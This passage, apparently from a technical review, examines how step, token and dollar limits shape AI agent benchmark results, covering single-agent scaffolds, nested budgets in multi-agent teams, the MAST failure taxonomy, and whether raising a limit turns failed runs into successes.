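| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% | 32.6 | 39.3 |

The first three models passed far more tasks in fewer steps. The change was largest for Opus on the memory tasks, where its pass rate rose from 8.7% to 54.3% and its average run fell from 49.4 steps to 39.3. An average of 49.4 means that at least 80% of the screenshot runs lasted 48 steps or more, so the limit probably ended most of them. Opus got stuck at the checkout on the food order when it had only screenshots. Once it had the text as well, it placed the order and posted the chat message in 22 steps.

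Agents that received the text could also get extra actions, such as tapping a button by name or opening an app without finding its icon. Some of the saved steps probably came from these shortcuts, which varied between models because they depended on the software connecting each provider's model to the phone.

GPT-5.4 Mini also used fewer steps with the text, but it passed 21 tasks instead of 35. On tasks involving several apps, its passes fell from 11 to one. It was the model most likely to give up when it had the text, so its runs were probably shorter because it stopped early, not because it worked more efficiently. With the text, Gemini 3 Flash used about ten more steps per run and passed just one more task, so it may well have hit the limit more often. The same change can therefore reduce steps for one model and increase them for another, and a lower average is an improvement only if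 the pass rate doesn't fall.

The screenshot results are closer to what a user would get from a phone agent today. Extracting the text requires a Mac running Apple's developer software, so Jang and colleagues treat it as privileged access that a deployed agent would not have.

### One step limit for three coding scaffolds

Coding scaffolds take very different numbers of steps to do the same kind of work. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared runs by SWE-agent, OpenHands (another open-source scaffold) and Prometheus, which maps the whole codebase before making changes. They counted each thought, action and result separately, so one pass through the agent loop can add three events. The table gives their counts for SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench in which people have checked that the tasks are solvable.

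| Scaffold | Average successful run | Shortest successful run | Longest successful run | Average failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 events | 18 | 295 | 99 |
| Prometheus | 147 events | 28 | 546 | 221 |
| SWE-agent | 152 events | 58 | 447 | 180 |

A limit of 57 events per run would eliminate all of SWE-agent's successes, the shortest of which took 58, but could leave many of OpenHands' successes intact. A limit of 100 events would be almost twice the length of an average OpenHands success but only about two-thirds the length of an average SWE-agent success. SWE-agent may simply take smaller steps, so neither result would mean that it was worse at repairing software.

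OpenHands probably already had its own limit. Its longest successful and failed runs all ended at 295 to 297 events, both here and on another set of tasks, as they would under a cap of about 100 passes through the loop. SWE-agent and Prometheus had runs well beyond 300 events. If OpenHands was capped, the published lengths partly reflect each scaffold's limits, and a few of the OpenHands runs might otherwise have been longer.

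The scaffolds also used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect. SWE-agent ran with Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands with an earlier Claude Sonnet, and Prometheus with Devstral Medium. On the other set of tasks, where Prometheus used GPT-4o, its successful runs averaged 87 events, compared with 147 here. Either the model or the tasks could have caused that difference.

Some scaffolds have internal limits that step or dollar counts don't capture. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that Prometheus often failed because it reached a recursion limit, which appears to cap how far its internal processes can continue. In one task, a code-checking tool ignored its settings for which files to skip. Prometheus hit the recursion limit while trying to reproduce the bug. It still found the cause, but spent so long researching how the settings worked that it hit another limit before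 writing any code. OpenHands solved the same task with one large edit.

### Comparing scaffolds by tokens

One way around the differences in step size is to compare scaffolds by the tokens they use. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, did this for five scaffolds and three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They plotted the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent per task, up to 2 million, and used the area under the curve as a score. For N tasks, where t_i is the number of tokens used to solve task i, this comes to:

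Score = (1/N) × the sum, over solved tasks, of max(0, 1 − t_i / 2,000,000)

A solution that uses almost no tokens earns nearly full credit, one that uses 1 million earns half, and one that uses 2 million or more earns none. An agent that solved three of four tasks, using 0.5, 1 and 3 million tokens, would score (0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 31%, despite solving 75% of the tasks.

SWE-agent scored 21.8% with the model Qwen3-32B and 5.1% with GPT-4o-mini, mostly because it solved 28% of tasks with Qwen3-32B and 10% with GPT-4o-mini. The rest of the gap is because its solutions with GPT-4o-mini were more expensive. It kept 51% of the credit it could have earned for the tasks it solved with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78% with Qwen3-32B.

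Fan and colleagues connect the low score to what they call "expensive failures". With GPT-4o-mini, SWE-agent used an average of 8.9 million tokens on a failed task and 1.9 million on a solved one. An unsolved task earns a score of zero whether the agent used 10,000 tokens or 10 million, so two agents with the same score could have very different bills and limit-hit rates.

The cost of failure depends heavily on the scaffold. All five rows in the next table use GPT-4o-mini.

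| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Tokens per failure | Tokens per success | Model calls per failure | Model calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 10% | 8,867,000 | 1,865,000 | 192 | 82 |
| OpenHands | 12% | 775,000 | 472,000 | 34 | 35 |
| AutoCodeRover | 12% | 328,000 | 25,000 | 44 | 10 |
| Agentless | 26% | 58,000 | 54,000 | 82 | 84 |
| Agentless-Mini | 20% | 33,500 | 44,000 | 2 | 2 |

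Agentless follows a fixed procedure of finding the relevant code, writing several possible patches and choosing one using test results. It makes about the same number of calls whether or not it succeeds, so a limit set comfortably above its normal use would almost never end a run. SWE-agent lets the model decide when to stop, so a model that makes no progress can keep running until it hits a limit. The fixed procedures also solved more tasks in this comparison, but the models tested are older and fairly weak, and may benefit more than stronger ones from being told what to do next. The averages for successes are rough, since each scaffold solved only about five to 13 tasks.

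The scaffolds also had different limits. SWE-agent had a limit of $1 per task, while the others kept their default limits on steps or attempts. At the prices Fan and colleagues list, the average of 8.9 million tokens would cost about $1.33, so many of SWE-agent's failures with GPT-4o-mini probably ended at the $1 limit. Discounts for text the model had already processed could explain why this estimate is above $1.

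The main reason SWE-agent made more calls with GPT-4o-mini than with Qwen3-32B is probably that GPT-4o-mini stops less readily. Fan and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4o-mini's low price let it make more attempts before the money ran out, but Qwen3-32B is even cheaper on their own price list. A failed Qwen3-32B run averaged 37 calls and would have cost about six cents. Unless the real bills were far higher, those runs must have ended for some reason other than the $1 limit, most likely because the model submitted an answer.

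### Which models suit which scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the same models ran in two scaffolds. The table shows two of these benchmarks, Online Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites) and SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 software repairs). The generalist scaffold in the last column uses the same tools for every benchmark and allows up to 200 steps.

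| Model | Online Mind2Web, SeeAct | Online Mind2Web, Browser-Use | SWE-bench Mini, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Mini, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | 46% | 12% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.7% | 18.3% | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | 50% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | 24% | 2% |

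On the web tasks, GPT-5 scored 14 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SeeAct and six points lower with Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's with SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception. On the software tasks, every model did better with SWE-agent than with the generalist scaffold, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was about half as high and o3's was zero.

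The scaffold also changed how much the agents spent. GPT-5 cost an average of $0.57 per task in SeeAct ($171 in total) and $2.45 in Browser-Use ($736 in total), where it solved fewer tasks. A limit of $1 per task would have been well above GPT-5's average cost in SeeAct but less than half its average cost in Browser-Use.

Failing agents can behave very differently even in the same scaffold. On the software tasks, the generalist scaffold solved nothing with o3 and cost $586, while with o4-mini on high reasoning it solved one task and cost $32. Each o3 token cost less than twice as much as an o4-mini token, so o3 must have used about ten times as many. It probably continued for many more steps, perhaps to the limit of 200, while o4-mini stopped early. The costs are only indirect evidence of this, because Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the limit.

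### Does extra reasoning use up the limit?

Some models have a setting for how much they reason before each action. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their detailed results show that accuracy fell in 17, stayed the same in four and rose in 15. Extra reasoning therefore lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it, although their abstract describes a reduction in the majority of runs.

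Limits could explain some of the falls if agents that reasoned more hit them sooner. Longer reasoning doesn't directly use up a step limit, because a step counts once however long the model thinks. It could lead an agent to take more steps, for example to check its work, but that should also make the runs more expensive. In ten of the 17 falls, the total cost went down. The largest fall was for Claude Opus 4.1 on airline customer service, where accuracy dropped from 54% to 32% and the cost dropped from $180 to $140. That looks more like an agent stopping sooner than one running to a limit of 200 steps.

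A few cases fit the limit explanation better. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions with a 20-step limit, extra reasoning lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 28.1% to 23.8% and raised its cost from $9 to $16. Limits on time or context length are harder to rule out, because long reasoning could bring an agent to either limit in fewer steps, and the run could then both fail and cost less.

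Many of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so even the 22-point fall is 11 tasks, and a two-point fall is a single task. Kapoor and colleagues ran most configurations only once because of the cost. They published the logs, so other researchers could count how many runs reached a limit at each reasoning setting.

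## What changes when several agents share the work?

When a planner (also called an orchestrator) hands parts of a task to workers, the planner usually has a limit on rounds, each worker has a limit on turns, and one limit on money or tokens may cover them all. The limits are nested because workers act within the planner's rounds. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), where agents write computer-checked proofs, the orchestrator is limited to 50 model calls and each subagent to five turns. *BAMAS* (2025) lets a planner revise its plan at most twice and ends the whole run as soon as the total cost passes the budget.

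### A worker's loop in the planner's log

Suppose a planner and several workers are asked to repair a failing login test. The planner has 30 rounds at 5 cents each, each worker has 40 turns at 2 cents each, and a $3 limit covers all of their spending.

| Planner round | What the worker did | Worker turns | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the faulty file | 15 | $0.35 |
| 2 | Ran the same failing command until its turn limit | 40 | $1.20 |
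| 3 | The same, with a new worker | 40 | $2.05 |
| 4 | The same, with a new worker | 40 | $2.90 |
| 5 | Began the same command again | 3 | $3.01 |

The exit status records that the run hit its cost limit, which happened after five of the planner's 30 rounds. A log of only the planner's messages would contain five instructions to workers and four short replies. It would not show that the workers used 123 of their 138 turns on one command, at a cost of $2.46. Three workers also reached their own turn limits, but the run continued each time, so a count of exit statuses would miss them. A researcher who measured length in planner rounds would mistake this for a short run that reached its cost limit by chance.

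The turn limit kept the worker in round 2 from spending the remaining $2.60 by itself and gave the planner three chances to try something else. The same uncertainty affects the 19% of failed Reveree runs that ended at the planner's round limit, since that label doesn't show what the executors did in those rounds.

### Shared budgets and separate allowances

With a shared budget, one worker can spend money that the others need. Docker's *Budget*, a page of documentation for its agent software, describes one limit on the combined spending of all agents in a run. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for connecting agents, splits the budget instead. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the worker's allowance from the planner's, so they can't both spend the same money. If each worker in the example had an allowance of 40 cents, and any unspent money went back to the planner,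 each loop would end after 20 turns and the planner would reach a seventh round instead of a fifth, though all of those rounds might still be wasted.

Separate allowances make it possible to guarantee the total before the run starts. Let B_A be agent A's budget and c_A the amount it spends directly. The rule is that its own spending and its workers' budgets must fit within its budget:

c_A + (sum of its workers' budgets) ≤ B_A

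A worker with no subagents spends at most its own budget. A planner's total is its own spending, c_A, plus what its workers spend. Since the workers stay within their budgets, that total is at most c_A plus those budgets, which is at most the planner's budget, B_A. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so the whole team stays within the top planner's budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this and shows that it still holds when the planner retries or replaces a worker.

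The software has to correctly enforce the rule that workers' budgets must fit within the planner's. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so a planner could increase its own budget by assigning one to a worker. That version also kept running after the dollar budget was spent. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all can limit iterations and time, but none enforces this budget rule.

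When a planner agent calls a worker agent, Inspect applies their token and message limits differently. According to UK AISI, a worker's tokens count towards its own limit and every limit around it, but Inspect checks only the innermost message limit, so a worker's message limit temporarily replaces the planner's. Inspect also makes a fresh copy of a worker's limits for each call. If a planner calls a worker with a 100,000-token limit five times, that worker can use 500,000 tokens in total, subject to any limit on the whole run. The original limit records none of this usage, so an evaluator who checks only the original would miss it.

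A useful exit status for a team of agents would therefore include both the kind of limit and the agent it applied to. Inspect's error and Docker's stop message both identify which limit the run exceeded.

### Repetition and stopping in MAST

The best-known study of why agent teams fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published in 2025 by a group based at UC Berkeley. It introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes, and a collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The researchers built the taxonomy from a close reading of 150 runs. Human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used a language model to label more runs.

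Two of the modes bear directly on limits. "Step repetition" means that the agents repeat steps they have already taken without making progress, and it is the most common mode at 15.7%. "Unaware of termination conditions" means that they fail to recognize when the task is complete, and it accounts for 12.4%. "Premature termination", where agents stop too soon, accounts for 6.2%. (The same percentages appear in Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, as rates for a different set of runs, but they match MAST's breakdown so exactly that they were almost certainly copied from it.)

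The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. A run can have several labels. If the average run had three, step repetition would appear in about 47% of runs.

None of these is a limit-hit rate, because the first two modes describe what agents did during a run, not how it ended. Like a single agent, a team can repeat itself and then submit, or reach its cost limit without repeating anything. Agents that don't realize they have finished may order two unnecessary checks and then stop. Failing to notice that a task is finished probably causes many runs to hit limits, but finding out how many would require comparing the labels with the exit statuses.

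*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. This seems too strong, since every worker in the login example had its own context and most of them looped. Separate contexts can even create repetition that a loop detector would miss if it checked one agent at a time. In the proof-writing system, each new subagent searched the mathematics library afresh, whereas a single agent could reuse its early searches later in the run. The researchers let the orchestrator resume an old subagent instead of starting a new one.

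Labels from a model also call for some caution. *MASIF* (2026), which looks for failures that produce no error message, kept 1,048 of the MAST runs and dropped the rest, at least a third of the collection, because they had no verifiable outcome or could not be reproduced. When two people checked 45 runs that a model had labelled, they found 21 more failures in 11 of them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judge models disagreed about why the same multi-agent runs had failed.

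### MAST applied to IT operations

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark where agents diagnose outages in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash was used for 100 runs, and Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B for 105 each. All the runs used a single agent built with OpenAI's Codex software, so they test MAST's categories for repeating and stopping but provide little evidence about coordination.

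Premature termination was 46 points more common in Kimi K2's failed runs than in its successful ones, and unawareness of termination conditions was 43 points more common. The article gives these as percentage increases, but they are probably percentage points, because its figure of 52% for another failure mode matches a rise from 14% to 66% in the companion paper by Jha and colleagues. The article classes both ways of misjudging the end of a task as fatal, meaning that a run seldom recovers from them.

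Step repetition, by contrast, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Counting repeated steps would therefore be a poor way to predict which runs fail, at least on this benchmark.

The evidence on termination is less clear than the word "fatal" suggests. A run that stops with the right answer can hardly be labelled premature, so the label partly restates that the run failed. The article also describes Kimi K2 as sometimes "looping indefinitely", but every run in the data ended. Because the article gives no exit statuses, the looping runs could have ended at a limit, after a crash or when the agent gave an answer.

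### Moving the stopping rule into code

Sebin and colleagues recommend putting termination and loop control outside the model, with explicit stop conditions and detectors for repeated tool calls. In an earlier version of their analysis, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) reason that agents often lose track of their progress, so asking them to decide when they are finished relies on the same faulty tracking. Ordinary code could instead end the task when there is objective evidence that it is done, such as a cleared alert.

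Jha and colleagues built a system in which a controller written in ordinary code keeps a list of software components to investigate and passes them to the model one at a time. The model classifies each component as a cause of the outage, affected by it, or healthy. By default, the controller allows at most five visits to any component and requires at least two other visits before returning to the same one. It stops when the list is empty or the budget of visits runs out. The model then writes a diagnosis, even if the budget ran out.

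Each model had three attempts at each of 35 outages and was scored on how well it identified the cause in most of its attempts. GPT-5.1 scored 8.6% as an ordinary agent and 86.1% with the controller, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 74.3% to 92.1%. When the same procedure was described in the model's instructions, without the controller, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 74.3% to zero on a closely related measure. That is good evidence that a procedure can work in code and fail as an instruction. Ye and Tan cite similar evidence that models often exceeded a tight token budget when it appeared only in their prompts.

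However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The controller also chose what to investigate next and what evidence the model saw, and either could explain most of the gain. The controller also didn't always save tokens. GPT-5.1 read more tokens per run with it than without it (about 1.84 million versus 0.78 million), while Gemini 3 Flash read fewer (3.39 million versus 5.38 million).

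A detector for repeated tool calls is harder to justify from the same data. Sebin and colleagues call repetition benign because an engineer may query a metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. Jha and colleagues found that most repeated tool calls were retries of failed ones, with no sign of useful re-analysis. Their agent worked from saved data, so querying the same metric twice would return the same numbers. If the 310 runs used that set-up, as the matching models and run counts suggest, Sebin and colleagues' explanation can't be right. A sensible rule would block an identical call that has already failed but wouldn't end a run just for repetition.

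### Tokens spent after the first warning

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation a team of agents uses after its run first shows signs of trouble. The team, made up of an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent, attempted 165 questions at three levels of difficulty from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and tool use. Each run was limited to eight orchestrator steps and eight tool calls, with a soft limit of 25,000 tokens. The system raised a warning when, for example, the orchestrator repeated an action, several searches in a row found little new information, or tools kept failing.

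In one run, the question was about the indentation of a poem by Audre Lorde. The orchestrator requested the same search twice, opened one web page twice, opened another twice and then went back to the first. The search agent completed every request, so its record looked normal. The loop was in the orchestrator's decisions, the reverse of the login example. The run ended with the status "repeated_action_loop" after 11,749 tokens.

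In 98 runs, the system produced an answer that the orchestrator marked as usable, and in 67 it failed or stopped without one. Of those 67 runs, 56 had at least one warning. The last column gives the average share of their tokens that these 56 runs used after the first warning.

| Difficulty level | Runs | Failed runs | Runs with a warning | Tokens after first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22 | 23 | 54.5% |
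| 2 | 86 | 33 | 44 | 63.8% |
| 3 | 26 | 12 | 16 | 46.8% |
| All | 165 | 67 | 83 | 58.1% |

Stopping each run at its first warning would save more than half the cost, but it would also lose 27 of the 98 usable answers, because 27 of the 83 runs with a warning went on to produce one. In one such run, the execution agent failed three times and triggered a warning, but the system still gave an answer that its sources supported fairly well. Li and colleagues therefore treat warnings as a reason to change approach rather than to stop automatically.

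A usable answer can still be wrong. A model checked 30 of them, ten from each level, and judged only 12 correct. This definition doesn't count the tokens used on the other 18 as waste, though they arguably were.

The researchers also tried acting on the warnings in a pilot with ten level 2 questions. After a loop warning, the system had to vary its searches, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer. Of the two failures, one ended at the step limit and the other in a repeated loop. The share of tokens used after the first warning was 30.4%, compared with 63.8% for all the level 2 failures in the main experiment.

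That comparison is very weak evidence, because the 30.4% comes from the only failed pilot run that had a warning, while the 63.8% is an average over many runs. A lower share could also mean that the warning came later, not that the system wasted less afterwards. The eight usable answers aren't much stronger evidence. The original system produced usable answers to 62% of level 2 questions, and at that rate it would get eight or more out of ten by luck about one time in five. A convincing test would run both versions on the same, much larger set of questions and check whether the answers were correct.

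### How long would the runs have continued?

These studies show that agents often keep working well after visible signs of trouble, but when a limit stops a run, we can't tell how much longer it would have continued. If a run gets its first warning after w tokens and ends after L, the share spent after the warning is 1 − w/L. For a team that gets a warning at 5,000 tokens and reaches its limit at 12,000, the share is 58%. If the limit had been twice as high and the team had used all of it, the share would have been 79%, even with the same behavior up to the first cutoff. The 58.1% average therefore partly reflects the choice of an eight-step limit, and a study with a different limit could report a very different figure for the same system.

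The lower share at level 3 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Runs at that level used about twice as many tokens on average as those at level 1, under the same step limit. The teams may have wasted less after a warning, or the warning may have come later, when the limit was about to end the run anyway.

A tighter limit could also reduce the number of MAST labels a team gets for repeating itself or missing the point where it should have stopped, because the run can end before the agents have time to do either.

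Evidence of what happens without a limit is mostly anecdotal. Ye and Tan repeat an account from late 2025 in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

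## Would a larger limit have turned failures into successes?

The obvious way to find out is to rerun the failed tasks with a higher limit. The rescue rate is the share of those tasks that then succeed. If agent B from the earlier example reran its four cut-off tasks with 100 steps instead of 50 and solved one, its rescue rate would be 25%.

Published results are mixed. On the reverse-engineering benchmark Reveree, raising the cost limit by two-thirds turned only 10–14% of the runs that had hit it into successes. On iOSWorld's memory tasks, one model's pass rate tripled when it was allowed two-thirds more steps.

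### Separating the limit from luck

Rerunning a failed task with a larger limit also gives the agent a second try, and agents often fail a task once and then solve it under identical conditions. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeds every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Suppose there are 30 such tasks, and the agent solves the ten in the last group half the time. One run at each task would produce about 15 failures, ten on the tasks it never solves and five on the tasks it sometimes solves. Rerunning those 15 with the same limit would turn 2.5 of them into successes on average, or 17%.

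More generally, if p_i is the agent's chance of solving task i under the old limit, luck alone should produce a rescue rate of about:

R_0 = (sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)) ÷ (sum of (1 − p_i))

The numerator is the expected number of tasks that fail the first time and succeed the second, and the denominator is the expected number that fail the first time. An evaluator can measure R_0 by repeating the failed runs at the old limit. Only rescues beyond that rate are due to the larger limit.

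Another option is to save the run at the cutoff and continue it several times to estimate q_Z, its remaining chance of success. This avoids a fresh start but keeps every mistake the agent made before the cutoff, so a continued run might fail where a new run with the larger limit would succeed.

A cheaper method is to run every task once under a high limit, note when each success came, and work out what a lower limit would have cut off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot the results as a curve of success against tokens. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

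S(t) = (runs that had succeeded by the time they had used t tokens) ÷ (all runs)

Suppose five runs have a limit of 30 million tokens, and four of them succeed, after 1, 3, 8 and 20 million. Then S is 40% at 5 million tokens and 80% at 30 million. Three runs had not succeeded by 5 million, and two of them succeeded later, so the rescue rate is 67%. The same figure comes from the curve:

Rescue rate from t_1 to t_2 = (S(t_2) − S(t_1)) ÷ (1 − S(t_1))

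Both points on the curve come from the same runs, so a lucky second try can't inflate the result. However, the method assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which is doubtful if the agent can see how much budget it has left. The rate also counts runs in which the agent had already given up by t_1, which no limit could have turned into successes.

### Few rescues on Reveree

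For each limit they raised, Benkraouda and colleagues reran only the failed runs that had hit it. The table shows their results for the two limits. The counts follow from the published rates, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and change | Failures rerun | Rescued | Rescue rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 | 14% | 6–31% |
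| GPT-5, $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 | 10% | 4–26% |
| GPT-5, 30 to 50 planner rounds | 9 | 1 | 11% | 2–43% |

The runs that still failed mostly used up the larger allowance or hit a different limit. Benkraouda and colleagues read this as a sign of a "competence wall". The timing of the successes supports this reading. Across all models, 70% of solves came within two minutes and 85% within five, while failed runs went on much longer. Most of the time agents spent beyond the first five minutes therefore produced little, even under the original limits.

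Luck could also explain every one of these rescues. Each configuration had one attempt per challenge, and Benkraouda and colleagues didn't repeat the failures at the old limit. The invented example above had a higher rescue rate than any in the table, even though its limit didn't change.

On the other hand, the increases in the limits were small. GPT-5's extra planner rounds gave it even less room than they appear to, because the $3 limit stayed in place and runs that got past 30 rounds tended to hit that limit instead. A low rescue rate can also hide a reasonable gain in the score. Four more solves would lift Opus 4.7 from 62% to about 67% for two-thirds more money. The experiment shows that most of these failures needed more than $2 extra, but not whether $20 would have been enough.

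### Where more steps clearly helped

On iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues plotted how many runs had passed by each step, up to the limit of 50. When the agents received both screenshots and text, the curve for single-app tasks was flat by step 20, while the curve for multi-app tasks kept rising through step 40. Opus 4.6's pass rate on memory tasks rose from 17% at step 30 to 54% at step 50.

Opus had passed about eight of the 46 memory tasks by step 30 and 25 by step 50. In those 20 extra steps it passed 17 of the remaining 38 tasks, a rescue rate of 45%. The published instructions to the agents don't mention the limit, so Opus probably wasn't rushing to finish as the limit approached. With so few tasks, the final pass rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the pass rate rose by much more than that between steps 30 and 50.

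These curves show that a 30-step limit would have been far too low for Opus on memory tasks. They can't show how Opus would do with 70 steps, though further gains are likely when a curve is still climbing steeply at the cutoff.

Tasks with the same limit-hit rate can benefit very differently from a higher limit. The frontier models used all 50 steps in just over half of their failures on both multi-app and memory tasks. On multi-app tasks, though, most of the improvement had come by step 40, so many of the agents still working at step 50 were probably not close to finishing.

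The model matters too, since GPT-5.4 Mini levelled off instead of continuing to climb.

### From too few tool calls to enough

A limit that is too tight can stop mattering after a modest increase. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 102 chains of questions about research papers that the agents had to find themselves. Most chains had four to six questions, and an agent succeeded on a chain only if it answered every question correctly. *EpiBench* tested limits of five, ten and 15 tool calls.

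Dong and colleagues found that raising the limit from five calls to ten increased the success rate of every model they tested and sharply reduced the share of failures caused by the limit. Raising it from ten to 15 reduced those failures only slightly and left the success rate almost unchanged. They conclude that the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a figure or failing to reuse evidence found earlier.

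That is probably right for many of the failures, but another restriction stayed in place. In chains whose last question depends on earlier evidence, the agent had to answer that question from memory, with all tools switched off. More tool calls could help there only by letting the agent collect more evidence beforehand. At the default limit of ten, GPT-5.2 answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59% of the final ones. With tools allowed on the final question, success rose substantially. Raising one limit did little while another restriction still applied, as with GPT-5's planner rounds.

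### Much larger token budgets

The strongest evidence that larger limits can turn failures into successes comes from computer security. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave agents up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, with smaller gains for older models.

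On longer tasks, performance had not levelled off even at 100 million tokens. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI also measured how the token limit affects models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, here 80%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon on short security tasks from roughly two hours to 14. The institute has kept the lower limit for comparing models because, without it, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

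McFadyen and colleagues, who are also at AISI, extended the work to other subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, which has expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has difficult questions from many academic fields.
- Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the software benchmarks from earlier sections.
- HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

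The next table compares the highest limit in common use with the raised limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the limit, to adjust for how much the limit was raised.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
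| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the software benchmarks as having little headroom, but for Terminal-Bench that is mostly because its usual limit was already close to the raised one. Relative to the size of the increase in the limit, Terminal-Bench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. The starting limit matters a great deal. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from a limit more than 600 times as high.

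### More tokens or more guesses?

Some of these gains come from extra attempts rather than longer work. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. The agent learned whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the scaffold had saved the answer in the rest.

On Humanity's Last Exam, which normally allows a single answer, the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. The gain with feedback partly measures how well an agent can guess again after a wrong answer. Even without feedback, an agent could get credit for a correct answer that it later replaced with a wrong one.

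McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used a whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs did better once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the single long run was at least as good until the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro until at least 23 million. Ten attempts have more chances than one to succeed by luck, so the long runs on those two benchmarks must have achieved something the short ones couldn't. The FrontierMath results are less certain because they cover only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

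How the runs ended also suggests that an even larger budget would often have gone unused. A separate model stopped any run in which the agent submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. On FrontierMath, only about 5% of runs used all 10 million tokens, and nearly all the others ended with a correct answer or repeated ones. The exception was Terminal-Bench, where 13% of runs used up the budget when agents were told whether their answers were right. Those runs made up 39% of the failures.

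### METR's check

METR checks whether its limits are high enough by using a curve of success against tokens. After a set of runs, it calculates the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, at each level of token use. Runs unfinished at that level count as failures. If the curve flattens well before the limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't help.

A rise near the limit is harder to interpret. An agent that knows it is running out of tokens may rush to submit whatever it has, and METR reminds some agents to submit when their tokens are nearly gone. Either can produce a rise at the end of the curve, even if the agent finished the useful work long before. Raising the limit shows whether the agent needed more tokens. If it did, the horizon should lengthen. If it was only waiting to submit, the rise should move to the new limit without getting much higher.

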